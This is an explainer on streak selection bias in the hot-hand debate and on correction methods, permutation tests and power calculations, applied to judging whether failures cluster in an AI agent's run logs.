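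The test assumed that a player with a constant hit rate would, on average, show no difference between the two shares. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved this wrong in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Joshua Miller, the economist, is not the Miller of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) In a finite independent sequence, the share of successes right after a streak of successes averages less than the true rate, an error they call streak selection bias. Under the conditions the experiment aimed for, a player with a constant hit rate should appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after hits than after misses, so a gap of +4 points is about 12 points higher than chance would produce on average.

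### Three flips of a coin

The bias already appears with three flips of a fair coin and streaks of length one. Someone flips the coin three times, writes down every flip that comes right after a heads, and calculates the share of heads among the flips on the list. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips right after a heads | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
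| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the sequences leave the list empty, so they have no share. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

which is about 42%, although the coin is fair and has no memory.

Four of the eight flips in the six lists are heads, as expected. The bias comes from calculating the share of heads within each sequence and then averaging those shares. HHH contributes two heads and HTT contributes one tails, but both sequences count equally in the average. Heads tend to occur in sequences with longer lists, where each flip has less weight, so the average gives heads too little weight.

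The 1985 study calculated a share for each player and then averaged over players, so it had the same problem. Using only one sequence doesn't remove the bias, because the expected result for one person who flips a coin three times is also 5/12, as long as the list isn't empty.

Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate this bias with a lottery that looks fair. A ticket costs $5, and the seller flips a coin four times. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips right after a heads are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no flip follows a heads, the seller starts again with four new flips. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to a new round, so the ticket is worth only $4 on average.

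### Fewer failures left, and overlapping streaks

The bias has two sources, which we can separate using a log of five trials with exactly three failures (F) and two successes (S). We look at the trials that come right after two failures in a row. If the trials are independent, the ten possible orders are equally likely.

| Order | Trials right after two failures | Failures among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
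| FFFSS, SFFFS | 2 each | 1 each | 1/2 |
| SSFFF | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FFSFS, FFSSF, FSFFS, SFFSF | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| FSFSF, FSSFF, SFSFF | 0 | – | – |

The failure rate in each of these logs is 60%. But across all ten orders, only three of the nine trials that follow two failures are also failures (33%). The rate is lower because this is sampling without replacement, like drawing cards without putting them back. A streak of two uses up two of the three failures, leaving one for the other three trials.

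The average of the seven shares is lower still, at 2/7, or 29%. This second loss comes from overlapping streaks. In FFFSS, the first and second trials form a streak of two, and so do the second and third. The log therefore adds two trials to the list but counts only once in the average. Averaging thus gives less weight to orders that group their failures together, which are the orders in which a streak continues.

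Streaks of length one can't overlap. If a log has n trials and f failures, the expected share of failures right after a failure is exactly what sampling without replacement predicts:

(f − 1) / (n − 1)

For 10 failures in 50 trials, this is 9/49, or 18.4%, against an overall rate of 20%.

For longer streaks, overlap causes most of the bias. With 100 flips of a fair coin and streaks of five heads, removing five heads from a typical sequence leaves 45 heads among 95 flips, or 47%. The expected share of heads among flips that follow a streak is 35%, so overlap accounts for about 12 points of the 15-point shortfall from 50%.

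### The theorem and its proof

Miller and Sanjurjo's theorem covers any sequence of n independent trials, with n at least 3, that all have the same success probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. For any streak length k from 1 to n − 2, the expected share of successes among the trials right after k consecutive successes is strictly less than p. The expectation covers only sequences that contain at least one such trial, since the others have no share to average.

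The proof starts with a trial chosen at random from all those in a sequence that come right after k successes. The probability that this trial is a success equals the expected share of successes among those trials, so it is enough to show that this probability is below p.

Now suppose the random pick lands on trial t. If t is a success, the next trial also belongs on the list, but if t is a failure, none of the next k trials can be on it. The list is therefore shorter, on average, when t is a failure, and any one trial is more likely to be picked from a short list than from a long one. By Bayes' rule, picking t is evidence that t was a failure, so its probability of success, given that it was picked, is below p. The only exception is the last trial, whose probability stays at p because no trial comes after it. The average over all trials is still below p.

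In the three-flip example, when the first flip is heads, the second is on the list. If the second flip is tails, it is the only flip on the list and is certain to be picked. If it is heads, the third flip is also on the list, and the second is picked only half the time. So when the second flip is picked, it is twice as likely to be tails as heads, and its probability of heads is 1/3. When the third flip is picked, its probability of heads is 1/2. The two flips are picked equally often overall, so the probability that the picked flip is heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

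### How large the bias is

For streaks of length one there is a simple formula, which Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, derives in a few lines:

expected share = p / (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) − (1 − p) / (n − 1)

Janisch compares the bias to one that arises in estimating a variance. If an analyst measures a sample's spread around its own average instead of the true average, the result is too small. With streaks, the analyst divides by the number that happened to occur instead of the expected number, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

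No such simple formula seems to exist for longer streaks, but a computer can calculate the bias exactly. The table gives some values:

| Trials | True rate | Streak length | Expected share right after the streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1 | 6.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 1 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 3 | about 46% |
| 100 | 50% | 5 | 35% |
| 100 | 25% | 3 | 16% |

The bias generally shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer, but a long log of rare failures can be as misleading as a short log of frequent ones. An agent that fails 10% of the time has, on average, only about one streak of three or more failures in 1,000 runs. When a log contains exactly one such streak, the expected share of failures among runs that come right after three failures is only about 5%, however long the log is.

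Comparing the rate after successes with the rate after failures makes matters worse, because the two errors add up. The share after a streak of successes is too low, and the share after a streak of failures is too high. For streaks of length one, the expected difference between the two is exactly

−1 / (n − 1)

whatever the true rate. That is about −1 point for 100 trials, −2 for 50 and −5 for 20. For streaks of three, with 100 trials and a true rate of 50%, it is about −8 points. Switching to another standard measure doesn't necessarily help. The usual estimate of autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value in a series resembles the one before, also has an expected value of −1/(n − 1) when the values are independent.

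### The basketball data after correction

Miller and Sanjurjo reproduced the 1985 results from the original data. They then calculated the difference expected for each player under a constant hit rate, given the player's shooting percentage and number of shots, and subtracted it from the observed difference. This raised the difference from 6 points to 14 for a player who hit 54 of 100 shots, and from 7 to 24 for one who took only 50 shots.

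The correction raised the average difference from +3 to +13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. (The uncorrected average is 3 here instead of 4 because it leaves out one player who never took a shot right after three hits.) For comparison, the NBA's best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 season was 12 percentage points better than the median. The corrected difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players, which would happen less than 1% of the time if positive and negative differences were equally likely. The corrected difference averaged 10 points for streaks of four (standard error 6.9) and 5.4 points for streaks of two (standard error 3).

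Two later studies repeated both the 1985 result and its mistake. In one of them, Avugos and colleagues (2013) had Olympic players take 40 shots each, and the published figures imply that the players made about 52% of shots after three hits and 54% after three misses. But the difference expected by chance over 40 shots is −20 percentage points, so correcting for it changes the observed −2 to +18. Miller and Sanjurjo worked from the published table because Avugos and colleagues declined to share the raw data. The +18 figure deserves some caution because the correction is ten times the size of the original difference, so the result depends almost entirely on getting the correction right.

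Koehler and Conley (2003) found no hot hand in four years of the NBA's three-point contest. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of data from the contest and found a corrected average difference of +8 percentage points among the 33 players with at least 100 shots. In two other controlled experiments, with few players but at least 540 shots from each, the corrected differences were +7 and +4 percentage points.

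They concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion, although people may still exaggerate its strength. The bias has been proved mathematically, but it is less certain how much streakiness the corrected data show. Ritzwoller and Romano later found that the evidence in the 1985 experiment comes from a single player.

### Failure streaks in an agent's log

An agent fails 25% of its tasks, and a team gives it 100 tasks to test whether failures make further failures more likely. The team looks at the tasks that come right after three failures in a row. If the tasks are independent, the expected share of failures there is about 16%. An average share of 25% over many such logs would therefore be a sign of clustering, even though it looks like independence. The team could also mistake the 16% expected under independence for recovery.

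That second misreading is probably the more tempting one. A developer who sees an agent's failure rate fall from 25% to 16% after three failures might report that it "learns from repeated failure", though weighted coin flips would show the same drop. The bias can also make a forecaster look skilled. If each batch of 100 tasks is scored separately, someone who predicts a success whenever the agent has just failed three times in a row will be right 84% of the time on average, even though the agent succeeds only 75% of the time and the forecaster knows nothing else about it.

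A single log of this size is weak evidence either way. On average, only about one and a half of its 100 tasks come right after three failures, and about 30% of logs have no such tasks. In the remaining logs, the share is calculated from about two tasks, so it is usually a coarse fraction such as 0% or 50%. Even when tasks are independent, the share is 25% or more in about a third of these logs. The correct benchmark is 16%, but the team needs many logs to tell whether the share really differs from it.

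The arithmetic for one streak shows why the benchmark is so low. Three failures have just occurred, and the log contains no other streak of that length. The next task succeeds 75% of the time. The streak is then over, and the share is 0 out of 1. With a probability of 18.75%, exactly one more failure comes before the success, and the share is 1 out of 2. With a probability of 4.7% there are two more, and the share is 2 out of 3. The expected share is therefore

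0.75 × 0 + 0.1875 × 1/2 + 0.047 × 2/3 + … = 13.7%

Every streak that ends before the log does must add one success, and in a log with only one streak, that success has a large effect. Logs with two or more streaks raise the average to 16%.

Selection can create false patterns in incident databases too. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that the bias for streaks of length one has the same structure as Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases seem to exclude each other among hospital patients because every patient has at least one of them. Suppose a chatbot leaks private data in half of all cases and, independently, gives dangerous advice in half, but a database records only cases with at least one of these failures. Among recorded cases with a leak, half also involve dangerous advice. Among those without a leak, all of them do, because they wouldn't otherwise be recorded. Leaking data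 would therefore seem to make the chatbot's advice safer.

### Subtracting the bias

The most direct correction is to calculate the bias and subtract it. The team simulates, say, 10,000 independent sequences with the same length and overall failure rate as its log. For each sequence that contains a streak, it calculates the share of failures after a streak, and then it averages those shares. With 100 tasks and a failure rate of 25%, the average will be close to 16%, so the bias is about −9 points. Subtracting that bias from an observed share of 25% gives a corrected share of about 34%.

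The *Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) gives an exact alternative to simulation that works through the sequence one trial at a time. It tracks only the current streak length (up to k), the number of trials left, and how many failures and successes have come right after a streak. For each combination of these values, the computer adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach it. The result is the full distribution of the share, not just its average.

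Both methods require a failure rate, and the team has only an estimate of it. This matters when the log is short, since the size of the bias depends on the rate. A way around the problem is to keep the observed failures and shuffle their order. The average share over all the reorderings shows what independence would produce with exactly this number of failures, and Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, treat such an average as an estimate of the bias. (The permutation test uses the same reorderings to judge whether the observed order is significantly streaky.)

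For streaks of length one, the average over reorderings is the (f − 1)/(n − 1) given earlier. Say a log has 10 failures in 50 tasks, and 3 of the 10 tasks right after a failure also failed. The fair measure of clustering is how far the observed 30% is above the 18.4% that shuffling would produce on average. That gap is 11.6 points, compared with 10 points above the overall failure rate of 20%.

Subtracting the bias can be exact only if the trials are independent. If they are dependent, the bias has a different size, which nobody can calculate without knowing the form of the dependence. Miller and Sanjurjo simulated several kinds of streaky shooter and found that the bias was usually larger than for a constant shooter, sometimes far larger. Their corrected figure of 13 points is therefore probably too low if the players did have hot hands. For this reason, the correction is better for testing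 independence than for measuring the strength of any dependence.

The worst case in their simulations was a shooter who switches between a normal and a hot state that nobody can observe. An AI service could behave similarly if it sometimes ran in a degraded state. Suppose that an agent fails 20% of tasks normally and 40% when the service is degraded, that the service is degraded a tenth of the time, and that each state lasts much longer than a few tasks. After three failures, the probability that the service is degraded is only 47%, so the next task fails 29% of the time. After three successes, it fails 21% of the time. Even an endless log, which would have no streak selection bias, would show a gap of only about 8 points, although the true difference between the states is 20 points, because three failures in a row are a poor sign of which state the service is in.

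### Collecting the data differently

A team that hasn't run its trials yet can avoid the bias by fixing the number of post-streak trials instead of the total number. The team keeps running the agent until it has, for example, 50 tasks that came right after three failures, and then stops. The number of these tasks no longer depends on the outcomes, so the share that fail has no bias. This holds even if a streak raises the failure rate, provided the rate rises to the same level each time.

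Collecting enough tasks that follow a streak takes a long time. At a failure rate of 25%, one task in 64 comes right after three failures in a row, so collecting 50 of them takes about 3,200 tasks. At a rate of 10%, it takes about 50,000. The bias returns if a team stops early or throws out the logs that didn't reach the target.

Another approach works on existing logs. The analyst reads from the beginning until a streak of the chosen length appears, records the next trial, and starts counting again, so that no trial belongs to two streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo describe this for streaks of length one, and the same reasoning covers longer ones. With three coin flips, only the share of heads for HHT changes. The analyst records the second flip, a heads, and starts again, so the final tails no longer counts. The share rises from 1/2 to 1, which brings the average over the six sequences to exactly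 1/2.

This works because the recorded outcome doesn't affect how many more trials the analyst will record. But it discards data. With a failure rate of 50% and streaks of three, it records about one trial in 15, compared with one in 8 when streaks may overlap. It also fully removes the bias only if the trials are independent. If a failure makes later failures more likely, the recorded outcome affects how soon the next streak arrives, and some bias returns.

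### Pooling many logs

Teams that run the same agent many times can often use a simpler remedy. They combine all the logs and divide the total number of failures right after a streak by the total number of trials right after a streak. In the coin example, this means taking 4 heads out of 8 flips instead of averaging six shares. Each trial then has equal weight, and the remaining bias shrinks towards zero as the number of logs grows.

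Pooling logs is safe only if they all have the same underlying failure rate. If half of a company's agents fail 10% of the time, half fail 40%, and each runs the same number of independent tasks, the overall failure rate is 25%. But the weaker agents produce 64 times as many streaks of three failures, so nearly all the tasks that follow a streak are theirs, and the pooled failure rate after three failures is 39.5%. An analyst would see what looks like strong evidence that failures cause more failures, even though the tasks are independent.

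Giving each agent its own baseline in a regression removes this problem but brings back the streak selection bias, because each baseline comes from a single finite log. Miller and Sanjurjo faced both problems when they pooled the 2,515 shots from the 1985 experiment. The simple pooled estimate was +17 points (standard error 3.7), which is too high if some players were better than others. With a separate baseline for each player and a correction for the bias, the estimate was +13.9 points (standard error 5.8). A pooled estimate also describes the average shot, not the average player, so one very streaky player with many shots could produce a positive result even if most of the others showed no effect.

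### Comparing periods instead of streaks

Many claims about AI failures can be tested without looking at what follows a streak. To find out whether an update changed the failure rate, for example, a team can compare the trials before the update with the trials after it. As long as the team fixed the date and the number of trials in advance, the outcomes don't affect which group a trial belongs to. Each group's observed failure rate is then an unbiased estimate of its true rate, even in a short log, and the ordinary methods for comparing two rates apply. If 50 independent trials before the update and 50 after it all have a 25% chance of failing, the expected share of failures is 25% in both groups.

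This protection disappears if the team chooses the date in response to failures, as when it ships a fix after three failures in a row and counts those three in the "before" group. The failure rate will then seem to fall even if the fix does nothing, as with a patch shipped after the worst week.

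## Testing a sequence for streakiness

When an agent's failures seem to come in runs, a permutation test can check whether their order is unusual by comparing the sequence of outcomes with random reorderings of it. The test is valid for short logs as well as long ones. It needs no estimate of the true failure rate, and streak selection bias doesn't distort it. But it can't detect weak dependence between outcomes in a small amount of data, and most logs are small for this purpose.

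### The procedure

1. Before looking at the outcomes, choose the streak length k and a statistic that rises when failures cluster. The usual one is the failure rate right after k failures minus the failure rate right after k successes.
2. List the outcomes in the order in which the runs happened, and calculate the statistic.
3. Shuffle the outcomes at random and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this until there are, say, 9,999 values. Discard any shuffle in which the statistic has no value because a streak of the chosen length is missing.
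4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 149 of the 9,999 shuffles are at least as streaky as the real log, the p-value is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. We add 1 to both counts to include the observed order, which is one of the possible orders. Otherwise the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that with the added 1, the false-alarm guarantee holds even though the computer tries only a sample of the possible orders.

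If all trials are independent and have the same failure rate, every order of the same outcomes is equally likely. The real log is then one more shuffle, and it has at most a 5% chance of landing among the 5% most streaky. R.A. Fisher used the same reasoning in 1935 to test a colleague's claim to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He prepared eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would have a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

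Each shuffle has the same length and number of failures as the real log, so the statistic has the same bias in both and the bias doesn't affect the comparison. Ritzwoller and Romano also prove a converse, that any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly right for every constant failure rate must be a permutation test. In simulations, they examined a test that ignores the bias and uses a normal distribution centred on zero. With 100 trials and a failure rate of 50%, a test meant to give 5% false alarms gives only 2% for streaks of three and 1% for streaks of four, so it is far too cautious and will miss real streakiness.

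A small p-value doesn't show that one failure makes another more likely, since a gradual drift or sudden shift in the failure rate, or a log that lists the hard tasks next to each other, can also produce a small p-value. Runs that happened in parallel have no natural order, so the team needs to choose a rule for ordering them, such as by start time, before it sees the results.

### Ten runs by hand

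Suppose an agent makes ten runs with these outcomes, where F is a failure and S a success:

SSFFFSSFSS

Four of the ten runs failed. Of the four runs that came right after a failure, two failed, or 50%, compared with 40% of all runs. We use the number of failures that come right after another failure as the statistic, which is two here. With so few runs, we can count every possible order instead of shuffling.

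Six successes leave seven gaps where failures can go, including the two ends. Failures in the same gap form a block, and every failure except the first in its block comes right after another failure. The statistic is therefore four minus the number of blocks. For two blocks, there are 21 ways to choose two of the seven gaps and three ways to divide four failures between them (1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1), which makes 63 orders. The other rows follow in the same way:

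| Blocks of failures | Failures right after a failure | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 1 | 105 |
| 2 | 2 | 63 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |

Of the 210 orders, 70 are at least as streaky as the observed one, with two or more failures right after a failure. The p-value is therefore 33%, so the three failures in a row are less unusual than they look.

If all four failures had come in a row, the p-value would have been 7/210, or 3.3%. That is the only result here that would be significant at the 5% level. For an agent with three failures in ten runs, even three in a row gives a p-value of 8/120, or 6.7%, so the test cannot produce a significant result.

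### Several logs at once

Weak evidence from several logs can add up. Suppose five agents each make ten runs, and each log has four failures, two of which come right after another failure. Each log alone has a p-value of 33%. Together, the logs have ten such failures, while random orders would give six on average. Counting all the combinations of orders gives a joint p-value of 1.8%.

The analyst has to shuffle each log separately. Shuffling all 50 outcomes together would bring back the problem with pooling logs. If the agents had different failure rates, the real logs would look streaky even if every agent's runs were independent.

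A significant joint test shows that at least one log departs from a constant rate. Identifying which logs do requires testing each one and correcting for the number of tests. Ritzwoller and Romano use a stepwise version of the Šidák correction. With 26 logs, the smallest p-value must be below the Šidák threshold for 26 tests (0.197%). If it is, the next smallest must be below the threshold for 25 tests (0.205%), and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

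### One shooter out of twenty-six

Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the 1985 basketball experiment both by correcting the bias directly and by running permutation tests. The joint test for streaks of three was significant at the 1% level. Five players' individual results were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance.

Ritzwoller and Romano repeated the analysis for streaks of one to four, using two statistics: the hit rate after a streak of hits minus the player's overall hit rate, and the hit rate after hits minus the hit rate after misses. The last column gives the number of players whose results remained significant after the stepwise correction, for the two statistics in that order.

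| Streak length | Joint p-value, after hits against overall | Joint p-value, after hits against after misses | Players significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 30.3% | 7.2% | 0 and 0 |

Both joint tests reject independence for streaks of two and three. The smallest of the eight p-values is 0.4%. Running eight tests makes a low p-value more likely by chance, but even if the tests were independent of one another, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be only 3.2%.

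Only one player, listed in the data set as Shooter 109, stands out consistently. He began with nine misses in a row. Soon after, he hit 16 of 17 shots, then missed 15 of 18, then hit 16 in a row. For streaks of length one, about one in 10,000 reorderings of his shots is as streaky as the real order. The chance that any of 26 steady shooters would produce a p-value that low is about 0.3%.

After correction for the bias, his hit rate was 38 percentage points higher after a hit than after a miss. Taken literally, this means he shot like one of the best players in the NBA after a hit and like one of the worst after a miss. Ritzwoller and Romano doubt that this result generalizes much to other players. His long blocks of hits and misses could also have occurred because his hit rate changed a few times during the session, rather than because one shot affected the next.

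Without Shooter 109, only one of the eight joint tests is still significant, the one that compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses. Three other controlled data sets give similar results for streaks of three. The joint p-value is 0.8% in Miller and Sanjurjo's experiment with Spanish semi-professionals, 34% in a 1979 experiment by Jagacinski and colleagues, and below 0.1% in the NBA's three-point contest. Each of these data sets also has one player who is far streakier than the rest.

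### How many trials dependence takes

To calculate the power of these tests, Ritzwoller and Romano describe streakiness with two numbers, ε and ζ. In a streaky sequence, the probability of failure rises by ε after a streak of failures, and the probability of success rises by ε after a streak of successes. The share of sequences that are streaky is ζ, and the rest are independent. If ε is 0.05 and the usual failure rate is 50%, a streaky agent fails 55% of the time after a streak of failures and 45% of the time after a streak of successes. The gap between these two rates is 2ε, and its average over all sequences is 2ζε.

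For streaks of length one, the standard deviation of the measured gap is easy to find. If the failure rate is q, about nq of n trials come right after a failure and n(1 − q) right after a success. For independent trials, the variance of the difference between the two failure rates is therefore about

q(1 − q)/(nq) + q(1 − q)/(n(1 − q)) = 1/n

For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average gap must equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard deviations. Solving for n gives Ritzwoller and Romano's formula for the total number of trials in all sequences together:

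n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / (2ζε))²

Gelman (2015) made a similar calculation in a blog post, *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand*, for a hypothetical player who hits 50% of shots after a miss and 55% after a hit. With 1,000 shots, the standard error of the measured gap is about 3 points, too large to detect a 5-point effect reliably. By the formula, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,500 shots.

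If the effect begins only after three identical outcomes in a row, the test has far fewer useful trials. At a rate of 50%, the number needed is four times as large:

| ε | Share of sequences affected | Trials if the effect begins after one outcome | Trials if it begins after three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all | 620 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | half | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.038 | half | 4,300 | 17,000 |
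| 0.024 | a quarter | 43,000 | 172,000 |

The 0.038 comes from professional basketball. It is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA players' shooting percentages. Ritzwoller and Romano consider it generous to suppose that half of all players vary this much from one moment to the next, since that makes a single player almost as variable as the league. Putting the number of shots in each experiment into their formula gives the power to detect even this generous effect:

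| Experiment | Shots | Power if the effect begins after one outcome | Power if it begins after three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 experiment | 2,515 | 60% | 24% |
| Jagacinski and colleagues | 3,240 | 70% | 29% |
| NBA three-point contest | about 5,600 | 89% | 41% |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's experiment | 8,400 | 97% | 54% |

Researchers on both sides have mostly studied streaks of three, but none of their experiments was large enough to test those reliably. An AI team can collect 17,000 runs more easily than a basketball team can collect 17,000 shots, but few teams run one agent on comparable tasks that often. With a log of 200 runs, a team can detect streakiness only if it is about as extreme as Shooter 109's.

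The test has the most power when k matches the streak length at which the effect begins. If the effect begins after one outcome, using k = 3 takes four times as many trials as using k = 1. Using k = 1 for an effect that begins after three outcomes also takes four times as many trials as using k = 3. If the team doesn't know where the effect begins, k = 2 is a sensible compromise, because it takes only twice as many trials as the best choice in either case.

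### When failures are rare

These sample sizes assume a failure rate near 50%, and most agents worth deploying fail much less often. For streaks of length one, the standard deviation is 1/√n at any failure rate, so a gap of a given size in percentage points takes about the same number of trials to detect at 5% as at 50%. But a gap that is moderate at 50% is very large at 5%. For ε = 0.05, the gap is ten points, so an agent with an overall failure rate of 5% would have to fail 14.5% of the time after a failure and 4.5% after a success.

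Suppose instead that the failure rate right after a failure is 10%, double the overall rate of 5%. The rate after a success must then be about 4.7%, a gap of 5.3 points, and the formula gives about 2,200 trials. About 110 of those trials would be failures. Five or six of these failures would come right after another failure if the trials were independent, compared with about eleven under the doubling. The normal approximation behind the formula is too optimistic with counts this small. The alarm level is ten failures that follow a failure, and the power is closer to two thirds than to 80%.

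Longer streaks are hopeless at this rate. For streaks of length k, the variance of the gap is about

q(1 − q)/(nq^k) + q(1 − q)/(n(1 − q)^k)

With k = 3, this is 4/n at a failure rate of 50% and 380/n at 5%, so detecting the same gap takes 95 times as many trials. Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 2,500 trials at 50% and 235,000 at 5%. At 5%, only one trial in 8,000 comes right after three failures in a row, so only about 30 of those 235,000 would. For an agent that rarely fails, the team should use k = 1 or not run the test.

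### Hidden states

So far we have assumed that one outcome directly changes the probability of the next. The system may instead move between good and bad states that nobody records, as in the earlier example of a degraded service. The dependence is then harder to detect, because the logged outcomes reflect only part of the difference between the states.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its runs in the good state and 60% in the bad one. It spends half its time in each, and each state lasts for many runs. After a single failure, the probability that the agent is in the bad state rises only from 50% to 60%. The next run therefore fails with a probability of

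0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

After a success, the probability of failure is 48%. The 20-point difference between the states has shrunk to a 4-point gap, which by the formula takes about 3,900 runs to detect. If the team had recorded the servers' state, it could have compared the two failure rates directly with about 75 runs in each state.

Stone (2012), in *Measurement Error and the Hot Hand*, described this problem for basketball and showed that the correlation between consecutive shot results can be close to zero even when the correlation between the underlying probabilities is close to one. This happens because most of the variation in a pass-or-fail outcome is luck. In the example, the states account for a variance of 0.01 in the failure probability, while the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The correlation between consecutive outcomes therefore can't exceed 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, however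 stable the states are.

A longer streak is a better signal. After three failures in a row, the probability of the bad state is 77%, and the gap between runs after three failures and runs after three successes is about 11 points. Fewer runs follow such streaks, but the larger gap more than compensates, so by the same approximation, tests with k = 2 or k = 3 need about 2,100 runs instead of 3,900.

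This could explain why the joint tests on the 1985 data found evidence of streakiness for streaks of two and three but not for streaks of one. Miller and Sanjurjo make this argument, and add that the 1985 study's other tests, of the number of runs and of serial correlation, are nearly equivalent to the test for streaks of one (k = 1). An AI team that finds no correlation between consecutive outcomes therefore can't conclude that its service never has bad hours.

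Another approach is to model the hidden states explicitly. *Can the hot hand phenomenon be modelled?*, a 2023 paper on basketball, uses a hidden Markov model to estimate from the results when a team was probably in a hot or cold phase. The model draws on the whole sequence instead of only the outcomes right after a streak. But it requires assumptions about how many states there are and how the system moves between them, and neither can be checked with short logs. Logging the server, the software build and the load is easier and gives a clearer answer.

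### Where the hot-hand dispute stands

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Miller and Sanjurjo wrote in 2018 that the hot hand is real and that believing in it is no illusion. Ritzwoller and Romano agree that some players' shooting is not random at least some of the time. But they object to any claim about how common or strong the effect is, and consider the data too few to show whether it is small or large. In a later paper with Shaikh, they suggest that drawing such firm conclusions from these samples is circumstantial evidence of belief in the law of small numbers.

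A significant result from a low-powered test still stands, but its estimated size is unreliable. Suppose the true average gap in the 1985 experiment was 3.8 points, as in Ritzwoller and Romano's generous scenario. Miller and Sanjurjo's corrected estimate had a standard error of 4.7 points, so an estimate would have to exceed about 7.7 points, twice the true gap, to be significant in a one-sided test. The corrected figure of 13 points may well be exaggerated in this way, although hidden states bias the estimate downward.

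The evidence for streakiness is thin without Shooter 109, but it does not depend entirely on him. Miller and Sanjurjo found five players individually significant, including him. The other four came from the remaining 24 players, and chance would produce four or more only about 3% of the time. This agrees with the one joint test that stays significant without him, which uses the same streak length and comparison.

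*Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) tested the 1985 data with e-values. An e-value works like the payoff of a bet against the hypothesis of no hot hand. If the hypothesis is true, a stake of 1 returns at most 1 on average, so a large payoff is evidence against it. The results favoured no hot hand over an effect that begins after one hit, but gave substantial evidence for an effect that begins after two or three. The permutation tests found the same pattern in the same shots, so this result doesn't count as a replication.

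New data matter more, and Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) analyse four controlled experiments in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, including one that tested the same players in several sessions over six months. They accept that there were too few 1985 data to test individual players, but report strong evidence of a hot hand across the data sets and within individual players over time. The repeated sessions are the best answer so far to the objection about a single outlier, because a player who is streaky by luck in one session is no more likely than anyone else to be streaky again months later.

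Other recent work points to a narrower effect. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022) found a hot hand in only a small subset of players. Lantis and Nesson (2024) reanalysed the three-point contest and found it only for consecutive shots from the same spot. A 2026 study of online chess found no hot hand. On balance, some players almost certainly have hot hands in some conditions, but nobody has a reliable figure for the typical size of the effect.

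Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, argues that the more interesting question was always whether people exaggerate the hot hand. He accepts the bias correction and puts a rough 95% interval of 4 to 22 points around the estimate of 13. But fans in the 1985 study expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a gap of 8 points. Later studies with much more data put the actual gap between 0 and 2 points, and streak selection bias doesn't affect them because the free throws in their data come in pairs.

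Simonsohn also points to the bets that the Cornell players placed on their own shots. The correlation between the last result and the next bet was 0.40, while the correlation between consecutive results was 0.05. Miller and Sanjurjo replied that such bets are a very poor measure of the probabilities people have in mind. A player whose estimated chance of a hit moves from 49% to 51% may switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit, so a tiny change in belief can look huge. Ritzwoller and Romano also think the existing evidence can't be used to compare beliefs directly with the real effect. They propose asking observers to state a probability before every shot, paying them more for greater accuracy, and collecting enough shots to measure the real effect as well.

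## Separating contagion, mixed difficulty and drift

A significant permutation test shows that failures came in an unusual order, but not why. Similar tasks may be next to each other in the log, or one failure may help cause the next. An outage or a broken grader may affect many runs at once, or the failure rate may change over time. Each cause calls for a different response. For example, redesigning an agent's memory won't fix a streak of failures that occurred because the hard tasks came last.

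Economists face this problem when they study unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, which may be because unemployment itself damages their prospects or because they were always more likely to lose a job. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this true state dependence if the experience itself changes the probability of repeating it, and spurious state dependence if lasting differences between people only make it look that way.

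He illustrates this with people who draw red and black balls from urns. If a red ball stands for a failure, there are three ways to get runs of red:

- People have urns with different mixes, so someone who has drawn many red balls probably has a redder urn. This is unequal difficulty.
- Drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. This is influence.
- Somebody swaps some of the balls between draws, whatever the last draw was. This covers outages and drift.

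In Heckman's data on married women's employment, past work did affect later work among older women, but estimates that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly overstated the effect.

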